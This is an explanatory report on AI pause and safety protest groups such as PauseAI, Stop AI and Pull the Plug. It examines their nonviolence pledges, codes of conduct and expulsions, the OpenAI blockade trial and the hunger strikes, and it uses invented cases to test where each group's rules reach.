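# How AI safety and pause groups reject violence: codes of conduct, expulsions and public statements

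## The groups, and what a promise of nonviolence can cover

Several campaign groups in Europe and the United States want to pause or ban the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence because they believe that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, could lead to human extinction. Stop AI, one of these groups, argues in its proposal that no experiment could prove such a system would never want something fatal to people, and that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Some campaigners speak of a risk, while others are close to certain. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's. One cautious company could not prevent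 that while its rivals carried on, so the groups direct their demands at governments, or at all the companies together.

The same belief makes outsiders ask whether members will stay peaceful. Most people accept some force in defence of a life, and someone who thinks a handful of companies are about to kill everybody might conclude that almost any force is justified. Emile Torres, a prominent critic of AI safety and of effective altruism (the philanthropic movement that pays for much AI safety work), warned in 2025 that people in that community might start discussing "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings", according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls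 for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, cautioned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

Stop AI's proposal recommends barricading AI offices and data centres, on the ground that a criminal record will not matter if everyone is dead, and it calls for "everything possible, short of violence". The belief has made these campaigners willing to break the law, but they say it will not lead them to violence. Their reasons are partly practical, and they cite research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth which found nonviolent campaigns about twice as effective as violent ones. An outsider may still wonder what would restrain a member who stopped believing that nonviolence works better.

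### The organisations

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its name was inspired by an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now the group's largest single funder. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It is now a federation with groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Its members march, hand out leaflets and lobby, and the organisation rejects lawbreaking. PauseAI US is a separate American organisation that also campaigns for a pause. Its leader is Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training who used to work on wild animal welfare. PauseAI US keeps to lawful demonstrations and meetings with members of Congress.

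Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI before founding Stop AI in 2024. By PauseAI's account, they left because its leaders would not let them organise illegal protests. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out". Stop AI, which works in the San Francisco Bay Area, seeks a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. It uses civil disobedience, the open, nonviolent breaking of laws for a political end, usually while accepting arrest. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traces the approach to the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

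Pull the Plug has a more direct link to those groups. Frieda Lurken, a cofounder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, as Transformer reported in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group launched publicly in January 2026. It demands citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. It favours direct action, meaning protest that itself disrupts its target, and its members have interrupted a conference and an industry dinner in London.

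Stop the AI Race organises marches in San Francisco, the first on 21 March 2026. On its event page, the group asks the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if the others do too, and says the march "will be nonviolent". *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* describes a later protest on the group's behalf that called on the city's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause on frontier model development in San Francisco.

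Two other organisations do little or no street protest. ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup, and works through advertising and lobbying. Its best-known success was persuading British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, is a research nonprofit that now argues for an international treaty against superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to propose an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training.

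These groups sometimes work together despite disagreeing about tactics. PauseAI and Pull the Plug held a joint march in London in February 2026, and PauseAI's invitation promised that it would be nonviolent. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has since called disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive", because it lets AI companies present the whole movement as criminal. Agreeing on the word "nonviolent" was enough for the two organisations to march together, but it did not mean that they would forbid the same things.

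### Rules, pledges, disavowals and enforcement

People use "committed to nonviolence" to mean several things. The simplest is a rule that a group sets in advance for everyone who enters its spaces, whether or not they have agreed to it. PauseAI's community code of conduct, for example, applies at events and on online platforms, and bans threats, including the threat implied in publishing someone's private information.

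PauseAI's published code for protesters is a first-person pledge in which each participant promises to stay peaceful and not to provoke others. People may take a personal promise more seriously than a page of rules. But the pledge binds only those who make it, and it concerns behaviour during a protest, so it doesn't cover someone who joins the group's public chat server but never comes to a march.

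In a disavowal, a group rejects an act or threat after it happens and denies any part in it. A disavowal alone is weak evidence of peaceful intent, since almost any organisation, sincere or not, would want to distance itself from a firebombing. A refusal to condemn one would be much stronger evidence about the group's intent. Stop AI's proposal promises in advance to disavow anyone who does something violent ("we will condemn them"), but it does not promise to remove that person or call the police.

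Those steps are enforcement, which means acting on a particular person's conduct. PauseAI's community code lists the possible responses, from an informal reminder and a formal warning through suspension to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. A group can expel a member, as Stop AI did with Kirchner in 2025, but with a stranger on an open forum it can only block the account and, if the danger seems real, report it. A group can also enforce nonviolence without a written code, for example by expelling a member who threatens someone, and publishing a code doesn't guarantee that a group will apply it.

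### From harsh words to state force

Groups also differ over which acts they mean to rule out. Under the heading "Nonviolence", PauseAI's protesters promise to refrain from both verbal and physical aggression. Stop AI's proposal sets no comparable limit on speech. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps govern the AI company Anthropic. A PauseAI protester who did the same would have broken the group's promise of nonviolence, though few people would describe the act as violence.

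A threat is more serious than an insult because it puts a particular person in fear of harm. Talk that approves of harm in general falls between the two. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired the podcast host John Sherman in 2025 to run its public engagement and soon parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. A rule against threats might not have covered that remark, since he named no victim and announced no plan.

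The next category is trespass and obstruction. On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down outside. A jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespass and other charges. The district attorney said in CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) that the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, defended the blockade as civil disobedience, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. There is some room to argue about whether even this familiar kind of protest is nonviolent, because although sitting in a doorway injures nobody, a chained door could be dangerous in a fire.

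Sabotage means deliberately damaging or disabling property or equipment without intending to injure people. Obstruction can turn into sabotage. Africanews' *Netherlands* (2026) reported that around 100 demonstrators entered the building site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam, using ladders and a hole that activists had cut in the fence. The organisers were a Dutch activist collective and a climate campaign, neither of which belongs to the AI safety movement. Organisers can promise to be peaceful themselves, but it is much harder to promise that everyone who turns up will be. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reported that the climate group Fossielvrij had planned a peaceful action during a later protest there, but another group apparently joined in and broke through the fences. Police arrested between 150 and 200 people.

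Injuring people is the only act that every reading of "nonviolent" forbids. Attacking a house with fire, as someone did to the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, belongs in this category rather than under sabotage because people may be inside.

Lawful force by states is another separate matter. Stop AI wants governments to make companies shut down and destroy their general-purpose models, and someone would have to enforce the bans in Scher's treaty. Governments enforce laws with police, courts and prisons, and enforcing a treaty against a country that defied it might take harsher measures, such as a military strike. A campaigner can reject all private violence and still want states to use such force, just as a person can want a law against burglary without being willing to beat up burglars. A strike that a government orders to uphold a treaty differs from a murder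 by a lone activist in who acts and on what authority, though Torres's warning put military strikes and targeted killings in one phrase. A pledge about how protesters behave does not cover whether the signatory would support such a strike.

### An invented case: the power cable

Suppose a volunteer proposes cutting a data centre's power cable at night, when the building is nearly empty. She says the plan is nonviolent because nobody will be hurt. On its website, the group says only "we are nonviolent".

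If violence means injury to people, her argument is plausible as long as her facts are right. They may not be, because she could electrocute herself, or the computers could be running a hospital's records. If violence includes the destruction of property, her proposal is violent. The sentence on the website is compatible with either definition, so members who disagree about her proposal could both cite it.

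PauseAI would not need to have that argument, because it rejects lawbreaking and cutting the cable is a crime, whether or not it is also violent. Stop AI cannot settle the matter that way, because it breaks the law on purpose and its proposal recommends blockading data centres. It has to rely on the words "peaceful" and "violent", which the proposal does not define. The tradition of civil disobedience helps somewhat, since people who practise it usually act openly and wait for the police, whereas this volunteer plans to come at night and leave before morning. A plain statement that members do not damage property would help more.

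Forbidding the act does not settle what organisers should do about the volunteer, who so far has only talked. They could explain the rule to her, remove her from the group or warn the data centre, and a statement of principle does not specify which. The loss of electricity is hardly the issue, because many members of these groups would be delighted if an inspector switched off the same building under a treaty.

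### Timeline

- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, which protests outside Microsoft's Brussels lobbying office on the 23rd, a date from PauseAI's own list.
- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI after PauseAI rejects illegal protest.
- 22 February 2025: Stop AI members chain the front door of OpenAI's offices.
- November 2025: Stop AI expels Kirchner after he allegedly assaults a fellow member and renounces nonviolence; OpenAI locks down its offices.
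- December 2025: Reichstadter, whom Stop AI also removed in 2025, enters jail for allegedly violating an order to stay off OpenAI's premises, Goldman reports.
- January 2026: Pull the Plug launches in Britain.
- 28 February 2026: More than 300 people join the London march of PauseAI and Pull the Plug, by the count of PauseAI (2026).
- 21 March 2026: Stop the AI Race marches past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
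- 10 April 2026: An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home; PauseAI and Stop AI condemn the attack and say the suspect was never a member.
- June 2026: A San Francisco judge sentences Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail for the 2025 blockade.
- 14 August 2026: Kaufmyn begins her term, which custody credits cut to seven days, according to IBTimes UK.
- Later in 2026: PauseAI breaks with PauseAI US.

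## PauseAI's written rules for protesters, members and volunteers

PauseAI has one code for protesters and another for its whole community. Its Safeguarding Protocol explains how to handle a report that somebody may come to harm, and volunteers must also accept a volunteer agreement. PauseAI US has its own agreement and stricter checks at its protests.

### The protesters' code

PauseAI has had a code of conduct for protests since at least early 2024. Its list of protests already had a section on the code before the demonstration outside OpenAI on 12 February that year.

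PauseAI's current code has eight clauses. In the first, on nonviolence, protesters pledge to keep "a peaceful and nonviolent demeanor during the protest". This promise covers only the protest itself, so a protester who behaved well on Saturday and threw a brick through an office window on Sunday would not have broken it. The clause also bans verbal aggression, a broad term that PauseAI does not define. Screaming abuse at an engineer surely counts, but a chant accusing a chief executive of gambling with children's lives might or might not, depending on who is judging. Whether an attack on someone's character can breach a promise of nonviolence became an issue in PauseAI's later break with PauseAI US.

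The reason given at the end of the clause is that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI's guide for protest organisers similarly says that some people already think the campaigners are crazy, so campaigners must be careful not to confirm this. PauseAI's *FAQ* adds that there is no evidence of protests backfiring unless they are violent. All these arguments are about what works. They should persuade most people who care about the cause, but perhaps not someone who believes that a particular attack would work or would never be traced to the movement.

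PauseAI called violence "morally wrong" in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, a post it published after the attacks on Altman and his home. It said it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help. Like any disavowal, the post is weak evidence of what PauseAI thought before the attacks. This moral objection would do more good in PauseAI's code of conduct, which newcomers are more likely to read than an old blog post.

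Under the clause on compliance with laws, protesters accept responsibility for obeying local, regional and national law during the protest, and promise to follow police instructions that do not conflict with their "rights or safety". If officers ordered a lawful crowd to leave, a protester who stayed because she thought the order violated her right to assemble could argue that she had kept her pledge, even if a court later upheld the order. The exception would not help someone who blocked an entrance for reasons of conscience, as Stop AI's members did.

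In the code's safety section, protesters promise to report hazards and threatening behaviour immediately to the organisers or the police. Under "Responsibility", they also promise to report any violation of the code they witness to organisers "or other appropriate authorities". They can therefore go straight to the police, which is important if the person making threats is an organiser. But the code covers derogatory remarks as well as assaults, so few protesters are likely to report every violation, and it sets no specific penalty for failing to report.

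The other clauses have less to do with violence. Protesters promise to respect everyone present, including police and people who disagree with them, and to welcome people from different backgrounds. A solidarity clause commits them to avoiding statements or actions that might damage the movement's reputation. A loyal member could misread that as a reason to conceal a friend's threats, though the duty to report should rule out that reading.

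The last clause, "Action over doom", is a promise to concentrate on constructive dialogue and practical solutions. In its post about the Altman attacks, PauseAI acknowledged that some people feel powerless and have lost faith in democracy, and that at worst this can lead to violence. People who have practical things to do, such as attending meetings and writing letters, may be less likely to reach that point.

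### The community-wide code

PauseAI's code for the whole community covers much of what the words "during the protest" exclude, because it applies in the organisation's spaces all year round. It does not use the word "violence", but under the heading "Harassment and abuse" it bans threats, deliberate intimidation, stalking and unwanted physical contact. The ban on threats is not limited to threats against other members, so a message on PauseAI's Discord chat server threatening an OpenAI engineer would break the code even if the engineer was not a member.

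Hints of violence are harder to deal with. Under the code, a subtle misstep in conversation is not automatically a violation, but repeating the behaviour after somebody has pointed it out is. Moderators can therefore ask someone who posts a possibly menacing message to stop, and if the behaviour continues, they don't have to prove that the first message was a threat.

PauseAI's code lists seven possible responses to a violation: an informal reminder, a warning, a behavioural agreement, removal from a specific event, suspension, a ban and, "where appropriate", referral to the authorities. The choice depends on how serious the violation is, so a ban doesn't require a prior warning. No kind of threat is automatically referred to the police. Some discretion is sensible, because a teenager's stupid joke and a detailed plan to hurt someone could both count as threats. However, an outsider cannot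 tell from the code how PauseAI would respond to a particular threat.

While PauseAI assesses a concern, it can tell people not to contact each other, change seating or accommodation at an event, restrict access to certain channels, or suspend someone until the review is over. These interim measures are not findings of fault, so PauseAI can more easily act on a worrying message before anyone knows what it meant. They separate a person from other participants but don't keep that person away from an AI company's offices, and someone who is suspended may keep talking where no moderator can see.

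The code also protects people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Someone who has only heard a friend make an odd remark would probably wait for clearer evidence if they feared punishment for a mistaken report.

### The Safeguarding Protocol

PauseAI's Safeguarding Protocol directs reports mainly to the Designated Safeguarding Contact. Anyone who thinks a person is in danger should call emergency services first and then email the contact. They should write down what they saw or heard, using the person's own words where possible, and should not investigate or discuss it with other participants. Discord moderators watch the server day to day and must pass safeguarding concerns to the contact. PauseAI also promises to promptly remove content that amounts to harassment, abuse or a safeguarding risk.

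The contact acknowledges the report, assesses any immediate danger, decides whether to involve the police or child protection services, and chooses from the same seven responses as in the community code. The contact may share information with outside authorities if the law requires it or there is a risk of serious harm. PauseAI tries to respect the wishes of the person who made the report, but may act without their consent in some cases, including unlawful conduct and risks to "the wider community".

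PauseAI also requires a confidential record of the time, the people involved, the facts, the action taken and the reasons for it. If a member received a warning and later attacked somebody, police or a court might learn from the record why the contact had thought a warning was enough. The public probably would not, because PauseAI restricts access to a few senior people and has local leaders delete their own notes after submitting them.

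PauseAI's protocol directs reports about the safeguarding contact or a senior leader to a named external adviser or board contact, but the name is given as "to be confirmed". The next sentence states that an independent route "must always be available". The community code and PauseAI's Sexual Harassment Policy also leave the name unconfirmed. Under the Sexual Harassment Policy, the external adviser is also supposed to hear from people dissatisfied with the outcome of a complaint. Until PauseAI appoints someone, a volunteer worried about a leader's threats can go to the police, but has no independent person within PauseAI's system to ask for advice.

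PauseAI designed the protocol mainly to protect participants. Its stated purpose is to let everyone, including children, take part safely, and it has detailed rules on parental consent, photographs and private messages to minors. Its examples of safeguarding concerns are people who disclose harm, seem distressed or afraid, suffer harassment or isolation, or are in a vulnerable situation. They don't include a member planning to hurt a stranger at an AI company, although he might well show distress or a sudden change in behaviour. The general permission to act on a risk of serious harm would also cover him.

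Under the Sexual Harassment Policy, the safeguarding contact must acknowledge a complaint within three working days. In a formal case, the contact then interviews both sides and any witnesses, presents the allegations to the accused person, and decides the outcome, consulting senior leaders where appropriate. PauseAI has published no such procedure for a threat against an outsider. Three working days would be far too slow for a threat of imminent violence, and the instruction to call the emergency services first suits that case better. But the protocol has no guidance on judging whether somebody is likely to carry out an attack, or on warning the intended victim. The list of people with whom the contact may share information includes the police and the operators of online platforms, but not the security staff of a threatened company.

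These documents are older than the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. A copy of PauseAI's site index from 11 January 2026 lists the protesters' code and the volunteer agreement, but not the community code or the Safeguarding Protocol. Those two were also missing from a preview build of the site from about late February, but they appear in a copy of the index from 22 March, so PauseAI seems to have added them in the weeks before the attack. The indexes contain only titles and short descriptions, so they don't show whether PauseAI has since changed the wording. PauseAI has promised to review the protocol every year or after any "significant safeguarding incident". An attack by a non-member on someone outside PauseAI may not count as one, but it would be an obvious occasion to review the rules.

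### Stricter checks at PauseAI US

In November 2025, after WIRED reported on the alleged threat that had led OpenAI to lock down its offices, PauseAI US described its practice in a public statement. It said that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law. The group consults the authorities and any security staff at the site about its protests. Organisers check the signs and sometimes reject one because its words or images, such as blood, could suggest violence, even unintentionally. They also forbid exaggeration and figures of speech that someone could take for a threat. One volunteer's job is to make sure that protesters do not block the pavement.

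The pavement volunteer is useful because a crowd that drifts across an entrance can turn a lawful demonstration into a blockade without anyone planning it. Checking signs also lets organisers deal with a problem before a passer-by or an employee sees it, whereas PauseAI's codes depend more on somebody reporting it afterwards. PauseAI US was defending itself when it described these rules, and it had an interest in looking strict. Still, a journalist at one of its protests can see whether people are blocking the pavement or holding up pictures of blood, so these claims are easier to check than a general statement that the group is peaceful.

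As described in the statement, the American agreement is broader than PauseAI's pledge for protesters because the promise to be nonviolent and obey the law is not limited to demonstrations. The statement does not specify what happens to a volunteer who breaks the agreement.

PauseAI also has a volunteer agreement. On its joining page, PauseAI reminds people who want to help with its software to make sure they have signed it. According to PauseAI's *Join the Operations Team*, confirming the agreement gives a person the volunteer role on Discord, which is a step towards unlocking the team's channel. Newcomers can join the server and read and post in its public channels without confirming the agreement, and the community code is the relevant set of rules for them.

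### Three invented cases

If a protester brought a placard with a red handprint, to say that AI companies will have blood on their hands, the people checking signs at a PauseAI US protest could refuse it whatever she meant by it. PauseAI has no equivalent rule. The four tips on signs in its guide for organisers are to make them legible, simple and recognisable, and to avoid swearing because the media often won't publish it. An organiser could call the handprint verbal aggression, but that would stretch the term, and the promise not to damage the movement's reputation fits better. The organiser would have to decide on the spot, because PauseAI only requires a safeguarding contact or deputy to be present at events lasting more than a day. They would most likely ask her to put the sign away, and remove her from the protest if she refused.

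**A call to "act".** A user writes on PauseAI's Discord server that people have talked enough and it is time for someone to act. He may be planning to phone his member of parliament. PauseAI describes its culture as action-oriented, warns against the comfort of just talking, and tells members "We need to act". Its *FAQ* urges people to behave as if very little time is left. Because PauseAI uses this language on its own website, a moderator cannot reasonably treat the word "act" alone as a threat.

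The protesters' code does not apply, because there is no protest. The community code's ban on threats applies only if the message is a threat, and the message mentions no victim or act. A moderator would probably start by asking him informally what he meant. If he says he is going to a demonstration, the moderator need not do anything more. If he says that leaflets are useless and somebody should make the engineers afraid, the moderator should remove the message and alert the safeguarding contact, who can suspend him and decide whether to call the police. If he doesn't answer, the moderator has to guess what he meant.

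A volunteer who has been saying for weeks that people at OpenAI deserve whatever happens to them might tell a friend, over drinks after a march, that he is thinking of buying a gun. This may be legal, and he may want to go hunting. The protesters' code is of little use because the march is over. The community code applies only if a pub table counts as a PauseAI event, which people could argue about for a long time.

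The Safeguarding Protocol is more helpful here. PauseAI tells participants they can raise a concern without being certain, and it lists a sudden change in behaviour among the warning signs. If the friend thinks an attack may be close, he should call the emergency services immediately. Otherwise he should write down the remark and send it to the safeguarding contact, who decides how PauseAI will respond and whether it will inform the police. The friend can call the police himself whatever the contact decides. A permanent ban might be justified, but it would achieve little on its own because the banned man could still buy a gun.

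### Sabotage

Neither code contains the word "sabotage" or a specific rule against damaging property. This hardly matters during a protest, since protesters promise to obey the law and breaking a company's windows is a crime. But if a volunteer planned to cut a data centre's power cable at night, away from any protest or PauseAI space and without intending to threaten or injure anyone, it is hard to find a clause in either code that she would be breaking.

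PauseAI could easily explain its objection, since its post after the Altman attacks described the initiatives it believes in as "lawful and peaceful". It would very likely exclude her, but it would have to rely on that general policy, while PauseAI US could point to her signed promise to follow the law. PauseAI could remove this difference by adding property damage to the community code's list of unacceptable behaviour and applying the rule outside its own spaces.

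## Groups that break the law but rule out violence

Two activists left PauseAI because it insisted on obeying the law and they wanted to do more than march. Guido Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and according to UnHerd they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, neither of which PauseAI allows. Reichstadter had already gone on hunger strike for two weeks in April 2022, outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and said "Civil resistance works" in a video at the time.

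### The split

Kirchner's earlier group was No AGI, named after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match humans at most mental tasks. Transformer describes "No AGI" as an informal social media hashtag that Stop AI grew out of. No AGI and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024, so people who disagreed about lawbreaking could still organise a demonstration together at that point.

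The arrangement ended when Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to block OpenAI's doors and PauseAI's leaders refused. The two men founded Stop AI later that year. If Holly Elmore of PauseAI US did expel them, as she says, she enforced the group's rule against breaking the law before they had broken it. PauseAI lost whatever influence it had over them, but if they had stayed, it would have had to answer for the blockades that followed.

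In November 2025, after Kirchner allegedly threatened OpenAI, PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", Transformer reported. The joint protest in February 2024 does not contradict this, because Stop AI did not exist yet. But a journalist could not have learned from that sentence that PauseAI US had once organised a protest with Kirchner.

People from the two sides still attend the same events. Nearly 200 people joined the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reported that both PauseAI members and Reichstadter took part. Joining a march that someone else organized does little to endorse the other people there.

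### The blockade of OpenAI and the trial

In April 2026, Stop AI said that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism", according to Goldman. It had an obvious motive for saying so, because Sam Altman's home had just been attacked. But there is some earlier evidence for the claim. Thubron's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* described Stop AI as a non-violent civil resistance organisation in September 2025, two months before Kirchner allegedly renounced nonviolence.

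Before its blockade of 22 February 2025, the group announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of OpenAI's doors, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Such advance notice is normal in civil disobedience, though rare in other kinds of lawbreaking. The announcement, at least as KTVU quoted it, did not mention the chain and padlock that the protesters then put on the front door.

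OpenAI employees called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away, CBS News reported. The protesters refused to move, so officers cut the chain and arrested three people, including Reichstadter. The protesters had a lawful way to deliver their message that afternoon, but they wanted to stop people getting through the door.

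In November 2025, before the case came to trial, a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, according to Goldman. Transformer reported that the person was from the public defender's office and that the subpoena called Altman to appear at the protesters' trial. The incident made national headlines, but it differed from Stop AI's interruptions because serving a subpoena is an ordinary step in a court case and a lawyer's office carried it out.

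Wynd Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. She offered a necessity defence, arguing that breaking the law was necessary to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe.

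The jury rejected the defence, as the AI safety researcher David Krueger noted in NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. The jurors did not necessarily think Russell was wrong. A necessity defence generally requires the defendant to show that the danger was immediate and that she had no reasonable lawful alternative. Russell could help show how large the danger was, but it is much harder to argue that blocking one company's front door on a Saturday afternoon was the only way to reduce that danger, or that the blockade reduced it at all.

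The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count because of First Amendment issues, her lawyer said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. In June 2026, Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail and ordered her to pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service instead. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which her lawyer planned to challenge.

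Her supporters call her the first person imprisoned over a protest against AI. Reichstadter was booked into jail eight months before her term began in August, but for allegedly breaching a court order, so hers seems to be the first jail sentence. He said in September 2025 that he would go to trial that month over his own part in the blockades, but he evidently did not, since Kaufmyn was the first to be tried.

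### Reichstadter's hunger strike, jailing and removal

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had a letter delivered to the desk of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to stop developing AI and do everything in his power to end the AI race. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), he wrote on X, "We are in an emergency" and "Let us act as if this emergency is real."

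Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did: he wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say he would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did too. Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, now makes a similar demand of every company. Trazzi ended his strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet continued for a while, and Reichstadter coached him on nutrition by video call. Reichstadter's own strike lasted 30 days. UnHerd reported that neither company responded.

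A hunger strike outside an office can be legal, and it hurts only the person fasting, so it is hard to place on a scale that runs from leaflets to bombs. PauseAI's promise to obey the law does not exclude it, although most people would find it more alarming than a sit-in. It still puts pressure on others, because a striker whom the company ignores for long enough may die. It can also set a dangerous example for young people who are already frightened, which a march doesn't really do.

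In early December 2025 Reichstadter went to San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating a judge's order, made after a previous arrest, to stay off OpenAI's premises. Breaking an order directed at a specific person goes further than the original trespass, but it is still nonviolent.

Stop AI removed Reichstadter at some point in 2025. According to Goldman, the group disclosed this in an April 2026 post on X, saying that he and Kirchner had both left in 2025 and that "the current leadership" was deeply committed to nonviolence in actions and statements. Goldman's article gives no reason for Reichstadter's removal, and nothing in the coverage suggests that he threatened or hurt anyone. His removal should therefore not count as a case of Stop AI enforcing its rule against violence, although readers of the post could easily conclude that he and Kirchner left for the same reason.

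### Pull the Plug

The fullest account of Pull the Plug is an October 2026 Guardian article, which the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian report from srednja.hr, retells the same events and figures and credits them to the Guardian.

Pull the Plug had about 300 members by then, mostly aged between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Four members met in a bar near Waterloo Bridge to plan how to disrupt a tech industry dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. One was Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. She filmed while two others unfurled a banner in the hotel's function room and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia". People wrestled the activists out of the door, and the group posted an edited clip on Instagram.

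A month earlier, another member had climbed on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and made a speech about the incompetence of the men in charge of the technology. The speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram. These actions are mild compared with chaining a door. They take up a few minutes of the audience's time, and the main physical risk seems to come when somebody drags the speaker out.

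Pull the Plug's limits are less clear. Some of its activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and a member of Emma's cell used to glue herself to roads. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) encourages readers to find groups that organise "nonviolent direct action" and lists Pull the Plug as aiming to give ordinary people a real say in how AI is used. But the same list includes PauseAI, so being on it doesn't show what Pull the Plug permits. The Guardian article mentions no rule on trespass, property or threats.

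PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug in London in February, months before either of these interruptions. By October, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was warning that direct action would provoke "an immune response" from wider society. He did not say whether PauseAI would march with Pull the Plug again.

### The sit-in and hunger strikes of late 2026

Two groups protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading in New York. The first held a rally at which former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. At noon, members of the second group, Stop AI, sat down in front of the entrance, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Police arrested four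 of them at the request of the building's owner, took them to a station and gave them citations.

The first rally had its own time and speakers, so anyone who did not want to join a blockade could make a point and go home. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that more than 100 people demonstrated that day, but the crowd had thinned out by the time of the arrests. The protesters blocked the doors with their bodies, and neither report mentions a chain. This time the police could clear the entrance by carrying people away.

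One of the four was Reichstadter, who had addressed the crowd through a megaphone. He told KTVU that he was a cofounder of Stop AI, which is true whether or not he is still a member. KTVU called all four arrested people members of the group. Stop AI may have taken him back, or he may have sat down with the others as a former member. If he was not a member, removal from Stop AI means rather little in practice, because a group that protests on a public street can't easily keep a former member from joining in. Pho reported that, according to the police, the four would receive a court date.

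Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for a treaty between two powers, and warn its users directly about its product. He also urged Californians to phone their governor. A second protester had joined him by the third day, according to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Tom's Hardware). Callender was on his tenth day when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) asked on 2 December whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures.

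Callender told the site that it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go on for more than 40 days, and that OpenAI would be next. His fast relies on the company caring whether he lives, or at least about the press coverage if he dies, and it can't continue indefinitely. No group seems to have ordered or organised the fast, so no group's rules would have stopped it.

Pho noted a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. This gap does not have to mean that the advocates are insincere, as critics sometimes claim. Fournes could believe everything he says about the danger and still hand out leaflets, if he thinks leaflets are more likely to work. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reported that when Stop the AI Race marched again on 17 September 2026, dozens of people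 walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, where they asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. The article mentions chalk on the pavement but nothing more destructive.

### Property damage and the other acts

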